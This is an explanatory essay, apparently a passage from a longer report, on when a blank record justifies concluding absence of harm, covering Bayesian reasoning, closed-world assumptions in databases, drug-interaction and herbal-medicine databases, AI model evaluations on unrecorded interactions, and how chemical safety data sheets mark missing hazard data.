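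People seem to read motives into silence. Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, told 325 British participants about a politician who ignored a question on whether the government's tax reforms had worked. Participants took the silence as a sign that the reforms had failed, and as a stronger sign when the politician was the finance minister or was speaking in a parliament where lying was illegal. A model built from another group's estimates of the politician's bias, knowledge and need for accuracy predicted the eight average answers almost perfectly.

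Their other study, about a colleague who wouldn't say whether a co-worker had misbehaved, fitted the model less well. If the silent colleague was an enemy of the accused, the model predicted that people would draw the strongest conclusions when the two worked together every day and the question came up at an official enquiry. People did the opposite. Young and colleagues suspect that participants put the silence down to loyalty or fear of reprisals, but no version of the model that included loyalty reproduced the results. Doctors and software engineers also have reasons to keep quiet, such as lack of time, fear of a lawsuit or a confidentiality agreement. These usually just lower *d*, so silence counts for less. Silence counts against a product only when someone would have spoken up with good news.

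### Where the two numbers come from

The main weakness of the Bayesian view is that someone has to supply *p* and *d*. Harris and colleagues acknowledge that finding the right probabilities is a practical problem. In their experiment they asked the students for these probabilities, which is fine for predicting what students will think but doesn't show whether two drugs are dangerous.

The usual way to estimate *p* is to look at similar cases. If about one in ten pairs from two classes of drugs is known to interact, 10% is a sensible starting estimate for an unstudied pair from those classes. But every drug belongs to many classes, and the choice of class can change the estimate a great deal. This choice matters less when the evidence is good. When *d* is 99%, someone who starts at 1% and someone who starts at 50% both end up at 1% or less. When *d* is 5%, they end up at roughly 1% and 49%,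 nearly as far apart as before. So where nobody has studied the question, the result depends almost entirely on the starting guess. Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, treat this dependence on prior belief as part of what makes an argument strong or weak for a given person. They are careful not to claim that probability is a complete theory of argument strength.

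This still improves on the rule of three, which doesn't use prior knowledge. The pharmacist who worries more about the sedatives is using a higher *p*, and has good reason to, given how the drugs work. An AI model could do the same and explain why, but it couldn't honestly present the resulting number as something it learned from the blank record.

The other number, *d*, is harder to estimate for an AI model than for the medical profession as a whole, because it also depends on how well the model searches. *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model*, a paper on how people judge that something isn't there, argues that these judgements rest on self-knowledge, since you can conclude that a thing is absent only if you know you would have found it. Suppose doctors would have reported a real interaction 90% of the time, but the model finds such reports only half the time. Then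 *d* is 45%, and a 10% starting probability falls to 5.8% instead of 1.1%. A model that answers from memory may be poor at estimating how often it would have remembered a report.

One could try to estimate *d* by checking how many of the harms that are now well known were on record after, say, five years. The estimate will tend to be too high, because the sample leaves out harms that nobody has noticed yet. The blank record doesn't help estimate *d*, because it looks the same whether *d* is 5% or 90%.

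## The view that the source's completeness decides

A blank record can't show how likely a harm was to be recorded, so that information has to come from somewhere else. Logicians and database designers get it from a statement of what the source covers. In their view, a missing entry justifies the answer "no" if the source is complete for the question asked, and otherwise the answer is "unknown".

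Suppose a traveller wants to know whether a train leaves her town for the coast after nine on a weekday evening. The full weekday timetable at the station ends with a train at 20:50, so there is no later one. At home she has a copy of the same page, torn off just below the 20:50 line. It shows the same trains, but she can't tell from it whether there is a later one.

### Closed, open and local

Reiter (1977) named the two readings in *On Closed World Data Bases*. Anything that a database neither states nor implies is false under the *closed-world assumption* and unknown under the *open-world assumption*. Reiter illustrated the closed-world assumption with an airline's database. If he found no entry showing that Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse, he would conclude that it doesn't.

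The closed-world assumption saves a lot of work. In another of Reiter's examples, a school has four teachers and three students, and its database lists the four pairs in which one teaches the other. If someone asks which teachers do not teach student B, the database gives no names under the open-world assumption, because it never states that anyone doesn't teach B. The school would have to enter the other eight pairs as negative facts. A database of 2,000 drugs would have almost two million pairs to fill in. Under the closed-world assumption, any teacher not listed with B counts as not teaching B. But Reiter warned that this "presumes total knowledge about the domain", so the school could not use the assumption if it were unsure about even one pair.

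The rule can also lead to contradictions. Suppose a doctor reports that a patient on two new drugs suffered liver damage, and that one of the two must have caused it. Nothing in the report proves that it was the first drug, so under the closed-world assumption it wasn't. The same reasoning rules out the second drug, which contradicts the report that one of them was responsible. Reiter proved that this cannot happen in a consistent database made up only of plain facts and simple if-then rules, but the doctor's statement that one of two drugs caused the damage is neither a plain fact nor a simple if-then rule.

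In *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023) call the two assumptions "extreme stances". Silence never counts as "no" under the open-world assumption, and it counts as "no" too often under the closed-world assumption. Their running example is an entry on Marie Curie that lists Polish citizenship and the Nobel Prize in Physics. The closed-world assumption correctly implies that she was not Australian, but it also wrongly implies that she never held Russian or French citizenship and never won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

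The *local closed-world assumption* is a compromise that treats a missing fact as false only in the parts of a source that someone has declared complete. The traveller can see where her page is torn, so she knows it is complete down to 20:50. If it shows no train between seven and eight in the morning, there isn't one. A source can also be complete for some kinds of fact and not others, like a timetable that lists every departure but mentions bicycle spaces on only some of the trains that have them. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) gives the example of a record that shows a piece of software passed its tests but has no entry about approval for release. Under the local assumption, the software lacks approval if the record is complete for approvals, and otherwise its approval status is unknown.

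*Omnipotence Without Omniscience* (Golden, Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes an early program that worked this way, a software agent for managing computer files. After listing the files in a folder, the agent stored their names and separately noted that the list was complete. It then treated any other file as absent from that folder, but made no such assumption about folders it hadn't listed. It also used these notes to decide when to stop searching. Similarly, if an airline's own list of flights is complete and shows none under $80, there is no point in asking travel agents about that airline.

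### When the source fits the question

Min and colleagues state the rule formally. Let S(*q*) be the scope of the question and S(*E*) the scope of the source, meaning everything it sets out to cover. If nothing in the source supports "yes", the answer "no" is justified only when

the source is complete for S(*E*), and S(*q*) ⊆ S(*E*)

The symbol ⊆ means that the question's scope lies entirely within the source's. Razniewski and colleagues define completeness by comparing a source with an imaginary ideal one that contains every true statement on the subject. A source is complete for a kind of statement if it contains all the ideal source's statements of that kind.

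The second condition is easy to overlook because a source can be complete and still be the wrong source for the question. The two may differ in time, population or level. For example, an index may cover only a conference's main track when the question is about all tracks.

| Source, with nothing listed | What it is complete for | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weekday timetable | All weekday trains | Is there a weekday train after nine in the evening? | No |
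| Full weekday timetable | All weekday trains | Is there a Sunday train after nine in the evening? | Unknown |
| Torn weekday page | Weekday trains up to 20:50 | Is there a weekday train between seven and eight in the morning? | No |
| Torn weekday page | Weekday trains up to 20:50 | Is there a weekday train after nine in the evening? | Unknown |
| Warnings section of a 2024 drug label | Warnings printed on that label | Does the section name a drug approved in 2025? | No |
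| Warnings section of a 2024 drug label | Warnings printed on that label | Does the drug interact with one approved in 2025? | Unknown |

The last two rows are the relevant ones when an AI model answers a patient. The warnings section is complete in the sense that anyone can read it from the first line to the last. But the manufacturer finished it before the other drug was on the market, so the absence of a warning is very weak evidence about whether the two interact.

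Min and colleagues used real American drug labels in part of their test. They showed models either the full warnings and precautions section, one numbered subsection of it, or the short highlights at the top of the label. The phrase in question appeared in none of these, but only the full section justified a "no", and even that "no" applies only to what the section covers.

A source can also warn about a drug without naming it. Under Reiter's rule, a statement counts as false only if it does not follow from the database, and his airline database could state that all flights from Boston to Los Angeles serve meals without listing each one. Similarly, a label may warn against combining a drug with any strong inhibitor of CYP3A, the enzyme in the Paxlovid example. That warning applies even to a strong inhibitor approved years later, but a model that searches the label only for the new drug's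 name will miss it.

A complete source can also become incomplete. The file agent might know the length of every file in a folder, then lose that completeness when someone moved in a file of unknown length. Moving a file out did not have this effect. Similarly, a complete list of drug interactions stays complete when a drug is withdrawn, but approving a new drug creates a possible gap for every drug already on the list. Golden and colleagues had their agent attach expiry times to its beliefs, and an AI model could do something similar by giving the date of the label it relied on.

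A source can contain entries on a subject without covering it completely. In *On the Local Closed-World Assumption of Data-Sources*, Cortés-Calabuig, Denecker and colleagues imagine a register that lists every car owner living in the Bronx. It also lists a man who has moved to Queens, because the county keeps old records for a while. Someone who finds his entry might wrongly assume that the register is complete for Queens too. The researchers call the area where a source is complete its "window of expertise", and they store the description of this window separately from the data.

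### How anyone knows that a source is complete

Unlike the tear in the traveller's page, a gap in a database is usually invisible, though an outside count sometimes reveals it. If Curie won 37 awards and a source lists two, the source contains about 5% of them. Razniewski and colleagues call this share the source's *recall*.

One way to estimate an unknown total comes from biologists, who might catch seven fish in a pond, mark them and release them. If 40% of the next day's catch has marks, the seven were probably about 40% of all the fish, so the pond holds about 17. Two separately collected lists of drug reactions could serve as the two catches, and a small overlap would suggest that both lists miss a lot. But if entries in one list were copied from the other, the overlap would be large and both lists would look more complete than they are. The method also can't count reactions that neither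 list could include, such as a harm that no doctor thinks to connect with the drug.

A common shortcut is to assume that a source listing at least one fact of a certain kind about a subject lists them all. This often works in general collections of facts, especially for facts such as birthplace, since each person has only one. It fails for Curie's citizenships, and in a drug database it would mean that a drug with one listed interaction has no others.

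Some questions have no complete answer because nobody can say exactly what belongs on the list. A list of United Nations members can be complete, but Razniewski and colleagues doubt that a list of Einstein's hobbies could be, since it is unclear whether eating chocolate counts. "Interactions" may be as vague as "hobbies" unless the question specifies how serious an effect has to be to count.

### How people judge completeness

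Researchers who study argument call a complete source *epistemically closed*. Elsewhere in philosophy, as in Turri's *An Open and Shut Case*, epistemic closure is a different principle, about knowing what follows from other things you know.

Cummings (2020), in *Arguing from Ignorance*, considers whether the Belfast to Dublin train stops at Newry. If it did, the timetable would list Newry. The timetable doesn't, so the train doesn't stop there. This argument is logically valid, and Cummings says that two conditions support its premises. The timetable must be complete, and someone must have searched it thoroughly. Even when a source is complete, an AI model can fail to search it thoroughly, for example by reading only part of a long document.

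People seem to apply something like the local assumption without training. In their library catalogue experiment, Hahn and colleagues also had students rate two arguments from the catalogue's silence. The students gave an average of 6.2 out of 10 to the argument that a book is on the shelf because the catalogue doesn't say it is missing, but only 4.0 to the argument that it is not on the shelf because the catalogue doesn't say it is there. Perhaps they expected a catalogue to record absent books more reliably than present ones. They had to rely on their own experience of catalogues, so the result shows that people have views about what a source covers, but not that those views are accurate.

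A larger study varied the completeness of the evidence directly. Cummings (2013), in *Public health reasoning*, sent questionnaires to 879 members of the British public, disguised as a test of reading comprehension. Eight of the passages contained an argument from a lack of evidence, on subjects such as a new asthma drug or a food additive. People were more willing to accept "no evidence of harm" as a reason when investigators had a complete body of knowledge and had searched all of it. Some still had doubts. One man wrote that 40 years of use and many tests suggested the additive was safe but did not prove it.

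One of her passages was based on real events involving scrapie, a brain disease of sheep. In 1987, after a 15-year investigation in France and a review of the world literature, researchers concluded that scrapie does not pass to humans. Cummings considers that conclusion well founded. British scientists then used the conclusion, by analogy, to assess the risk from "mad cow disease", which the government later linked to a fatal disease in people. Even if the evidence on scrapie was complete, it did not cover whether the cattle disease could pass to humans.

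### Complete for reports, incomplete for harms

In the probability view, a complete source has a detection probability of 100%, so if it lists no harm, the probability of harm falls to zero, whatever it was before. For an incomplete source, recall serves as the detection probability, but an average can mislead. Suppose a database contains 900 of 1,000 real drug interactions, a recall of 90%. If 900 of the real interactions are between common drugs and 100 involve rare ones, and the database contains 880 of the former and 20 of the latter, its recall is about 98% for common drugs but only 20% for rare ones.

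The completeness rule ignores such differences. The traveller might have a copy of the timetable handwritten by a friend who tends to skip one train in ten. If the traveller initially thought a 21:15 train was as likely as not, failing to find it in the copy should lower her estimate to about 9%. The rule gives only "unknown", just as it would if the friend had skipped half the trains. That answer is sensible when nobody knows how much is missing, but it discards useful information when somebody does.

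A more serious difficulty is that a safety record could be complete for documented harms without being complete for actual harms. Razniewski and colleagues say that the closed-world assumption suits records such as a company's orders or a university's enrolled students. There the record more or less creates the fact, since nobody becomes a student without signing up. A timetable is similar, because the railway decides which trains to run and then prints its decision. But nobody decides whether two drugs interact, so a drug database could contain every documented interaction and still lack many that occur in patients. Its recall for actual harms would be impossible to calculate, because nobody has a full list of them.

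Cummings does not address this difference in her 2020 book. She imagines a trial of a cholesterol drug in 10,000 people, in which a panel of experts reviews the results and finds no evidence of harm. She writes that the panel "can safely conclude that the drug does not cause harm", and treats this argument as having the same form as the one about Newry. But the trial is not a complete list of the drug's effects. By the rule of three, even if nobody in the trial suffered a given harm, the drug could still cause that harm in 3 of every 10,000 users, or 300 in a million.

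A complete source can therefore justify saying "this label lists no interaction between these two drugs", but not "they are safe together". The rule gives "unknown" as the answer on safety for nearly every pair, even those in common use for decades.

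## Drugs with no known interaction

Drug databases seldom label a herb-drug pair "unknown" as plainly as the completeness rule does. Phan, Vo and colleagues (2026) compared four databases in *Herbal medicine use disclosure, database-flagged potential herb-drug interactions*. When they have nothing on a pair, Lexicomp uses "no known interaction", Medscape "no interactions found", Micromedex "unknown" and Stockley's "nothing expected". "Nothing expected" is a forecast about patients, while the other phrases describe only what the database contains. Phan and colleagues grouped all four under "none" to compare the databases. An AI model that does the same loses the difference between a pair that nobody has studied and one that an editor has considered and thinks harmless.

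How much a reader can infer from any of these phrases depends on how interactions get into a database and how many people have taken the two drugs together.

### How an interaction gets on record

Manufacturers test for some interactions. Typically, a couple of dozen healthy volunteers take a new drug alone and later take it with a second drug, and researchers compare how much of the new drug is in their blood each time. The study can be small because it measures an effect that would appear in nearly everyone, rather than a rare harm. An unchanged level is good evidence that the second drug doesn't affect how the body handles the new one. It is much weaker evidence that the drugs don't add to each other's effects, as two drugs that slow breathing can, because this can happen without changing their levels in the blood.

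Nobody can test every pair this way, so many interactions come to light only when a patient falls ill. The doctor then has to know about both drugs, suspect the combination and report it, and the editors of a database have to find the report convincing. Let *q* be the chance that one harmed patient leads to an entry in the database. If *m* patients have been harmed and their cases are independent, the detection probability is

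*d* = 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵐ

Suppose *q* is 2% and that the combination, if dangerous, harms one in 1,000 people who take it. Suppose also that the combination had a 10% probability of being dangerous before anyone checked the record.

| People who have taken both drugs | Harmed so far, if dangerous | Detection probability | Probability of danger after a blank record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 2% | 9.8% |
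| 10,000 | 10 | 18% | 8.3% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 87% | 1.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | Over 99.9% | Almost zero |

The database shows the same words, "no known interaction", for two very common drugs, where they can be strong evidence against a harm of this size, and for two drugs that few people combine, where they are almost no evidence. The figures are invented, and *q* could be far below 2% for a harm that is easy to attribute to age, such as a fall.

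### What a shared enzyme predicts

Pharmacologists can predict many interactions before anyone reports them. One drug can block the enzyme that breaks down another, as in the Paxlovid case. Suppose an enzyme clears a share *f* of a drug and other routes clear the rest. If a second drug blocks the enzyme completely, only the other routes remain, and at the same dose the average level in the blood rises by a factor of

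1/(1 − *f*)

If one drug completely blocks an enzyme that clears another, the second drug's level doubles if the enzyme normally clears half of it, and rises tenfold if the enzyme clears 90%. This is a rough guide, since few drugs block an enzyme completely. A drug can also lower another drug's level. *Consistency in causal reasoning for large language models* gives the example of dolutegravir, an HIV medicine, and carbamazepine, which is used for epilepsy. Carbamazepine makes the liver produce more of the enzymes that break down dolutegravir, so the HIV treatment may stop working.

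A mechanism like this raises the starting probability of an interaction in the Bayesian calculation. If knowledge of the enzymes puts that probability at 80%, and a real interaction would have a 5% chance of being detected and recorded, a blank record lowers the probability only to 79%. An AI model that searches only for reports on the pair will miss the mechanism, but could find it by looking up each drug separately.

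The prediction is about drug levels in the blood, and doubling the level of a drug with a wide safety margin may do no harm. But for a new drug, the prediction may be the only information available. *ColdDDI* (2026), a test for software that predicts interactions, responds to a flaw in how developers often check such software. They hide some pairs of drugs during training but include other pairs with the same drugs. The software can then learn that a drug interacts with many others and guess from that history, which a new drug doesn't have. *ColdDDI* also tests the software on drugs that never appear in training, so it has to use their chemical structure, the enzymes and targets they affect, and written pharmacology.

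Information about mechanisms can be missing too. *MARD* (2026), which describes another prediction system, gives the example of mephedrone and mosapramine. All 11 of the system's sources of evidence were empty for this pair, including those for enzymes, targets in the body and how each drug works. The prompt therefore told the model to consider abstaining, which is sensible for a system that may use only those sources. But pharmacologists know that mephedrone is a stimulant that releases dopamine in the brain and that mosapramine is an antipsychotic that blocks dopamine receptors, so one would expect the drugs to work against each other. An empty field for enzymes also doesn't mean that no enzyme breaks the drug down.

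### Combinations that few people study

A set of 2,000 drugs contains more than 1.3 billion groups of three, over 600 times the number of pairs. Interaction checkers generally work through a patient's medicines pair by pair, which can miss a danger that arises only when three are taken together. Suppose one enzyme clears 50% of a drug, a second enzyme clears 40%, and the kidneys clear the remaining 10%. A medicine that blocks the first enzyme doubles the drug's level, and a medicine that blocks the second raises it by two thirds. A patient might tolerate either increase. If both enzymes are blocked, only the kidneys clear the drug and its level rises tenfold. Someone on eight medicines has 28 pairs and 56 groups of three to check, and an AI model that has found nothing on any of the pairs has not checked the groups of three.

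Herbal products are a larger gap, because many are missing from the databases. Phan and colleagues interviewed 658 outpatients with chronic diseases at two Vietnamese hospitals and found that 320 were using herbal medicines. Of these, 135 took at least one plant that none of the four databases covered, most often the leaves of vối (a tree related to cloves) or pandan. The researchers called these plants "not evaluable" and left them out, which is more careful than counting them as safe. But their headline figure, that 31% of herb users had a potential interaction, is a share of all 320, so a person whose only plant was missing from the databases counts as someone with no interaction found.

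The databases also disagreed about the plants they did cover. Together they flagged 120 pairs, 104 of which appeared in only one database. The study's counts for the individual databases also add up to 120, which would mean there was no overlap. The exact overlap is therefore doubtful, but it was clearly small. As with the marked fish, this suggests that every list is missing a lot. It could also mean that some editors saw the same evidence as others but thought it too weak to include.

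The detection probability for herbs is likely very low. Only 13 of the 320 users had told their doctor or another health worker about the herbs, and a doctor who doesn't know about a herb can't report a reaction to it. According to *Harmonizing Vietnamese traditional and western medicine*, routine monitoring misses the vast majority of herb-drug interactions. Of the patients who hadn't told anyone, 53% believed that herbs are safe because they are natural, 45% saw no interaction with their medicines, and 36% said nobody had asked. Phan and colleagues think patients took the doctor's silence to mean that the herbs didn't matter, which is an argument from ignorance made without AI.

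Tests of AI models tend to avoid these gaps in the evidence. In *Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation–Based Large Language Model*, Hou, Gubili and colleagues (2026) tested answers about herbs and supplements for cancer patients. From a database of 317 products, they chose 26 with extensive clinical data. Like the pharmacists who dropped six questions in 2023, they left out the hardest cases for a model, which here were the herbs with few studies.

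### Why the FDA dropped the pregnancy letters

Pregnant women are seldom included in drug trials, so their doctors often have to decide with very little evidence. From 1979, American drug labels summed up that evidence in a letter: A, B, C, D or X. An A required adequate studies in pregnant women that had failed to show a risk to the fetus, and few drugs ever received one. Lexicomp's scale for drug interactions uses the same five letters, but its A means "no known interaction", which indicates a lack of recorded evidence rather than the evidence of safety that an A required on pregnancy labels.

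The letter C caused particular trouble because a doctor who saw it couldn't tell whether there was a warning sign or no information at all. According to *Pregnancy "Category C" Labeling*, an FDA notice about a task force reviewing the labels, C applied to drugs that had harmed fetuses in animal studies and had no adequate human studies. The regulation also gave a C to drugs that nobody had studied in either animals or pregnant women. Both kinds of drug appeared safer than those with a D, which had evidence of risk to human fetuses, but nobody knew whether the unstudied drugs were safer.

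People nevertheless read the letters as a ranking. Sandra Kweder, then a deputy director at the FDA, said the system "was misinterpreted as a grading system", according to Drug Store News' *FDA simplifies labeling medicine use during pregnancy*. The agency gave a similar reason for replacing the letters in its *Questions and Answers on the Pregnancy and Lactation Labeling Rule* (2014), calling them "confusing and overly simplistic" and a poor way to communicate risk. Under the rule, which took effect in June 2015, manufacturers describe the evidence in words. The FDA first proposed standard sentences about risk but dropped them because they had the same limitations as the letters. This is a reason to doubt that one stock phrase could solve the problem for AI answers.

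The rule improved how labels describe the evidence but didn't fill the gaps in it. The data come from published studies and from registries, in which some companies follow women who took a drug while pregnant. The FDA doesn't run registries, though it can require a company to. To reduce clutter, the FDA also lets manufacturers omit certain subheadings, including "Data", when they have no information to put there. A missing "Data" heading is therefore another absence of evidence. Manufacturers must include the risk summary, so an AI model should look there first. For drugs approved before mid-2001, manufacturers only had to delete the pregnancy category letter, and labels for over-the-counter medicines didn't change.

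In *Large language models show high clinical safety but differences in completeness*, rheumatologists gave four AI models high marks for safety on questions about pregnancy and breastfeeding. These overall marks don't show whether a model answers differently when a drug has no pregnancy data.

### What AI models answer

Most tests of AI models on drug combinations cover interactions that are already documented. Blotske, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models*, tested three models that are now dated (GPT-4o-mini, MedGemma-27B and LLaMA3-70B) on 750 scenarios they had written and three pharmacists had reviewed. The models were right 50% to 61% of the time when judging whether a proposed severity category for two drugs was correct, a task where guessing would have scored 50%. They scored 82% to 87% when choosing which of two drugs interacts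 with a third, and 69% to 80% when finding the one interacting pair in a list of four to six drugs.

In the list test, the prompt told the models to name one pair, and "no interaction" was not an available answer. The models missed the dangerous pair in a fifth to a third of cases, but they named a different pair each time, so this is not a rate of false reassurance. Blotske and colleagues also give inconsistent figures for the gravest category, X, which means that patients should avoid the combination. Their results imply that the models missed 20% to 26% of these pairs, while their discussion gives 24% to 30%.

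The two-drug task is more relevant to the question. Some of its wrong categories must have been "no known interaction" for a pair that does interact, and a model that accepted one of those misreported the record. The published scores combine these cases with all the other wrong categories. Blotske and colleagues also credit ordinary rule-based software with a perfect score on this task. They acknowledge that this holds for interactions in the software's own database, so the score is not evidence about interactions missing from that database.

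*RxSafeBench* has a similar problem, because its answer key treats the absence of a recorded risk as proof of safety. It consists of 2,443 simulated consultations, 1,380 of which involve an interaction. After each one, the model chooses among a drug that doesn't fit the symptoms, a drug that fits but is risky for this patient, and a drug that fits and is safe. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, chose the safe drug in 38% of the interaction cases, and the average for all eight models was 28%, which is worse than guessing. But the researchers picked the safe option by taking drugs that treat the same condition and checking that their entries didn't list the risk in question. The model also has no option to answer that a drug's safety is unknown.

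Newer tests with real or realistic prescriptions have other gaps. Huang, Sun and Liu (2026), in *Performance of large language models in prescription review*, gave five models 100 prescriptions from a Chinese pharmacists' competition. With internet access, the models found between 30% and 73% of the 33 interactions in the answer key. The key listed only problems, so the study measured what the models missed, but not how they handled drug pairs with no recorded interaction.

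*Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions* (Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues, 2026) reports on many answers about pairs of drugs with no known interaction. The researchers gave ChatGPT-5 the medication lists of 101 intensive-care patients in Turkey and asked it to report only interactions in the two most serious categories, D and X. They then looked up its 726 alerts in the interaction checker of UpToDate, a reference service for doctors.

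| UpToDate's category for the pair | ChatGPT-5 alerts | Share of all alerts |
|---|---|---|
| X, avoid the combination | 21 | 3% |
| D, consider changing the treatment | 59 | 8% |
| C, monitor the patient | 262 | 36% |
| B, no action needed | 35 | 5% |
| None | 349 | 48% |

Ceylan and colleagues describe the 349 alerts in the bottom row as a tendency to exaggerate. That may well be right for most of them. Intensive-care drugs are widely used, so a striking harm would probably have been detected, and ChatGPT-5 had no information on the patients' doses or kidney function. But UpToDate's "none" means only that it has no interaction on record. Some of the alerts may have been correct predictions from a shared enzyme or a shared side effect. No pharmacist judged the alerts one by one, and nobody checked what happened to the patients, so the study can't distinguish false alarms from undocumented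 hazards. The researchers accept that UpToDate is not a definitive standard. They also excluded pregnant patients and anyone on treatments that the databases don't cover, which removed many of the least studied combinations.

The study's 69.8% "sensitivity" measures how well ChatGPT-5's ratings of interactions as category D or X matched UpToDate's, not the share of dangerous interactions that ChatGPT-5 found. It comes from 84 patients who all had a D or X interaction according to UpToDate. By the study's own counts, the figure should be 44 out of 54, or 81.5%. The paper also mentions 25 category D interactions that ChatGPT-5 missed. If these are in addition to the 59 it flagged, it missed about 30%. The data need some caution, because the paper reports a median of zero UpToDate interactions per patient, which is hard to reconcile with 84 of 101 patients having a serious one.

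Other research has also found that models over-warn. Kim, Oh and Jeong (2026), in *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, reviewed 83 studies and noted that models which caught most known interactions often flagged many that were absent from the reference source. Counting these extra warnings as errors again assumes that the source is complete. The wording of the request probably matters too. Ceylan and colleagues asked for a list of dangers, and ChatGPT-5 gave at least one for every patient for whom UpToDate showed no serious interactions. A patient who asks "Can I take these together?" may instead prompt the model to say yes.

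The closest test of recent frontier models covers single drugs, not combinations. In *Confident but unsupported*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and three other models about the risk of liver injury from 47 drugs. The researchers' own search of PubMed abstracts had found no direct evidence on 38 of them. Answering from memory, the models declined to judge these 38 drugs only 5% to 33% of the time. They declined more often, though still in fewer than half of cases, on 25 recent or little-known drugs, whose short records may only reflect how few people have taken them. When Shi and colleagues supplied the search results and told the models to abstain if there was no direct evidence, all five abstained on all 38 drugs.

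This contrast doesn't show that the models treated a lack of evidence as evidence of safety. A model that answered from memory was never shown that the search had found nothing, and it may have drawn on a drug label or a textbook. The search also missed direct evidence on five more drugs, which a later check of PubMed found. The models that were shown the results were following an instruction to abstain. In a smaller experiment, Shi and colleagues gave two of the models the abstracts without grading the evidence, and these models abstained much more often than when they answered from memory. This is some sign that a model becomes more careful when it can see how limited the evidence is.

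Two experts also reviewed 24 of the answers that had rated a drug as low risk. One accepted all the ratings, and the other objected to three answers. In one of these, about the blood pressure drug aliskiren, the expert thought "low risk" was defensible, but the model had given a risk score of zero with high confidence, which could falsely reassure a reader.

No test appears to have isolated whether a 2026 frontier model infers "safe together" from "no interaction on record". A study could do so with three groups of drug pairs for which a database returns the same blank result. In the first group, a volunteer study has found no change in blood levels. In the second, nobody has studied the pair and nothing about the drugs suggests trouble. In the third, nobody has studied the pair but the two drugs share an enzyme. The researchers would ask each question as a patient might and let the model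 look up each drug, without telling it to abstain. Wherever possible, they would use drugs approved after the model's training ended, so that it couldn't answer from memory. A model that treats a blank result as evidence of safety would reassure the patient equally in all three groups.

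## Chemicals with no hazard data

Prescriptions record who was given a medicine, but nobody records who has handled a till receipt or breathed the fumes from a floor polish. If a chemical in one of these products slowly damages the liver, the people affected won't know they were exposed to it, and their doctors will have no reason to suspect it. Knowledge of slow harms from industrial chemicals therefore comes mostly from laboratory tests, and most chemicals on the market have had few.

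### How few chemicals have data

The number of chemicals depends on the list. *Toward Product Safety and Circularity* cites estimates of more than 350,000 chemicals and mixtures registered worldwide, and of 40,000 to 60,000 industrial chemicals in commerce. It counts 22,459 substances registered under REACH, the EU's main chemicals law. In *The Dose Makes the Poison*, the toxicologist Beate Escher (2026) puts that number at about 30,000.

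Hazard data are scarce for the chemicals on all of these lists. In the table below, the US figures come from *Leveraging high-throughput screening data, deep neural networks, and conditional generative adversarial networks* (2021). The worldwide figures come from *Uncertainty-aware machine learning to predict non-cancer human toxicity* (von Borries, Beckwith and colleagues, 2026). The other figures come from *Constraint aware and uncertainty informed QSAR modeling of Tetrahymena pyriformis toxicity*, which cites older work.

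| Chemicals | Kind of data | How many have it |
|---|---|---|
| About 85,000 on the US register | Rigorous toxicity data | 4,400, or 5% |
| Over 100,000 on the world market | Dose at which harm other than cancer begins | A few hundred to several thousand |
| Those sold in the US and EU | Toxicity to water life | 11% |
| The same | Build-up in living things | 1% |
| The same | How long they last in the environment | 0.2% |

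Suppose that testing is the only way to discover a harm, and that tests never miss one. If a random chemical on the US register were harmful, the chance that the harm would have been found is then about 5%, so a blank record is almost no evidence of safety.

Companies and regulators tend to test chemicals that are produced in bulk or already suspected of harm, so a lack of hazard data should be stronger evidence of safety for a common solvent than for an obscure dye ingredient. But in the early 1980s, the US National Research Council found that 78% of the most heavily produced industrial chemicals had not had even minimal toxicity tests, according to *The Matthew effect in environmental science publication*. Environmental measurements are also scarce. *How Many Chemicals in Commerce Have Been Analyzed in Environmental Media?*, a 2023 paper, found them for only 5.1% of the chemicals in the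 US inventory and 9.4% of those in the EU's.

### What "not classified" means

People who work with a chemical can read about its dangers in its *safety data sheet*, which the supplier writes under 16 fixed headings, such as first aid and disposal. The health section must list ten kinds of hazard, including skin corrosion, cancer and harm to reproduction. The United Nations' *Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS)* (2023) sets criteria for each hazard. A chemical is "not classified" for a hazard if nobody has shown that it meets the criteria, either because tests were negative or because nobody tested it.

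Under the UN guidance, suppliers who state that a hazard does not exist should "clearly differentiate" between having negative test results and having no information. They should leave no blanks and should say when data are missing.

*Commission Regulation (EU) 2020/878* (2020) made a stricter version binding in the EU. A supplier who writes "not classified" must give one of four reasons.

| Reason for "not classified" | Is it evidence of safety? |
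|---|---|
| Lack of data | No |
| Technical impossibility of obtaining the data | No |
| Inconclusive data | Very little |
| Conclusive data that are insufficient for classification | Yes, for that hazard and up to the threshold for classification |

In the last case, the supplier must write "based on available data, the classification criteria are not met". The EU prescribes this wording for when the data are conclusive, but "based on available data" is easy to misread as an admission that they are thin. According to REACH Online, a company that registers a substance without classifying it must also give its reasons.

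The UN's guidance includes a worked example about an invented substance used in surface coatings and toilet cleaner. Rats breathed air saturated with its vapor for up to eight hours and none died, so the example proposes no classification for inhalation. The entry for explosivity is "No data available". A summary that called the substance "not classified" for both hazards would hide the fact that only inhalation has data. The inhalation result also covers only vapor, and a spray could put more of the substance into the air than evaporation does. The substance is also harmful when swallowed and toxic through the skin.

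Official classifiers can distinguish a lack of data from a hazard category that doesn't apply. On one sheet from NITE, a Japanese government institute, the entry for inhaling a liquid's vapor is "Classification not possible due to lack of data". The entry for gases is "Not applicable", because the substance is a liquid.

The UN guidance also recommends against the words "harmless" and "no health effects", and the EU rules ban them along with any other statement that a substance is not hazardous. An AI model that puts a data sheet into plain language can easily introduce these words. It may also find no sheet for an untested chemical, since the UN guidance mainly calls for sheets on chemicals that meet the hazard criteria.

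### "No data, no market"

The EU has tried to make the absence of reported hazards more informative by putting the burden of proof on the seller, as the Cypriot labor ministry, MLSI, describes it. Under the principle of "no data, no market", a company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year must register it before selling it. According to *Registration*, a page from Ireland's Health and Safety Authority (HSA), the company must collect information on the substance's properties and assess its hazards, and the data required depend on the quantity. Missing data then count against the product instead of in its favor, as in an equivalence trial.

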